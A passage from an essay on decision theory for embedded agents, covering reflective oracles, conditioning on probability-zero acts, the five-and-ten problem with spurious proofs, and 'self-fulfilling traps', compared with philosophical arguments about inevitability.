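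An agent that predicts itself also risks contradiction. Suppose a program receives a prediction of whether it is more than 50% likely to output 1, then outputs 0 if the prediction is yes and 1 if it is no. A definite prediction would always be wrong. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) uses a "reflective" oracle, which reports whether a program's probability of outputting 1 is above or below a given figure but may answer at random if the two are exactly equal. In this case the oracle can answer yes half the time, so the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 50% and there is no contradiction. Nobody can compute such an oracle directly, but *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) gives an algorithm that approximates one by extending a partial oracle step by step and backtracking when it cannot extend it further.

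Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, use reflective oracles to design agents that predict both themselves and one another. They also propose a way to condition on an act of probability zero: give the act a small probability ε, then take the limit as ε shrinks to zero. For example, suppose an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself and is certain that both will cooperate. We can give "both defect" a probability of ε and "both cooperate" 1 − ε. However small ε is, if the agent defects, its copy is certain to defect too, so the agent does better by cooperating.

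This makes the conditional probability well defined, but its value depends on how we distribute ε. Consider again the agent that is certain it will take the 5:

| What gets probability ε | Probability of getting 10, given that it takes the 10 |
|---|---|
| Takes the 10 and gets 10 | 1 |
| Takes the 10 and gets 0 | 0 |

As ε shrinks, the probability that the agent will take the 5 and get 5 approaches 1 in both versions. We can rule out the second version only if we already know what the agent would get by taking the larger bill.

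Meulemans and colleagues also prove that something like the five-and-ten problem can arise without Löb's theorem. For any environment and any agents with deterministic policies, there are beliefs that make each agent's policy look best to it and that its experience never contradicts. For example, an agent may believe that any departure from its policy would be catastrophic, so it never departs from the policy and never finds out that it was wrong. They call this a "self-fulfilling trap". Agents that treat their own acts as evidence may be especially prone to it, because they can take departing from the policy as itself a sign that they live in a bad universe. Random experiments can free an agent from the trap, but they can also permanently disable the agent, and how to experiment both effectively and safely remains an open problem.

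### A third kind of failure

If taking the $10 is open to the agent, its failure to get $10 is not strongly inevitable, because taking the money would prevent that failure. "If the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing" is true as a material conditional but false as a counterfactual. The Idle Argument relied on the same ambiguity, but its conditionals are true whether or not anyone thinks about them, whereas the agent's conditional is true because the agent acts on it.

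E may look weakly inevitable, since the agent is already trying to get as much money as possible and still picks the wrong bill. But unlike the hotel guest, the agent has all the information it needs to find out what would work. It has the universe's complete code and can prove "if A = 10 then U = 10" in a few lines, so telling it this would add nothing.

A program with fixed code will always run the same search and find the same spurious proof. If this means the agent can't avoid its mistake, then in the same sense it can't take the 10 either, and E is strongly inevitable only because the agent has no other option. If the agent could have taken the 10 despite its code, it is hard to see why it couldn't also have reasoned differently, in which case E is inevitable in neither of van Inwagen's senses.

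The agent most resembles the Londoner who hears that she is going to die and stays at the table because she has given up. She may still be open to persuasion, but a programmer would have to change the order in which an agent like Benson-Tilsen's tests the payoffs. The agent would then take the $10 in the same universe.
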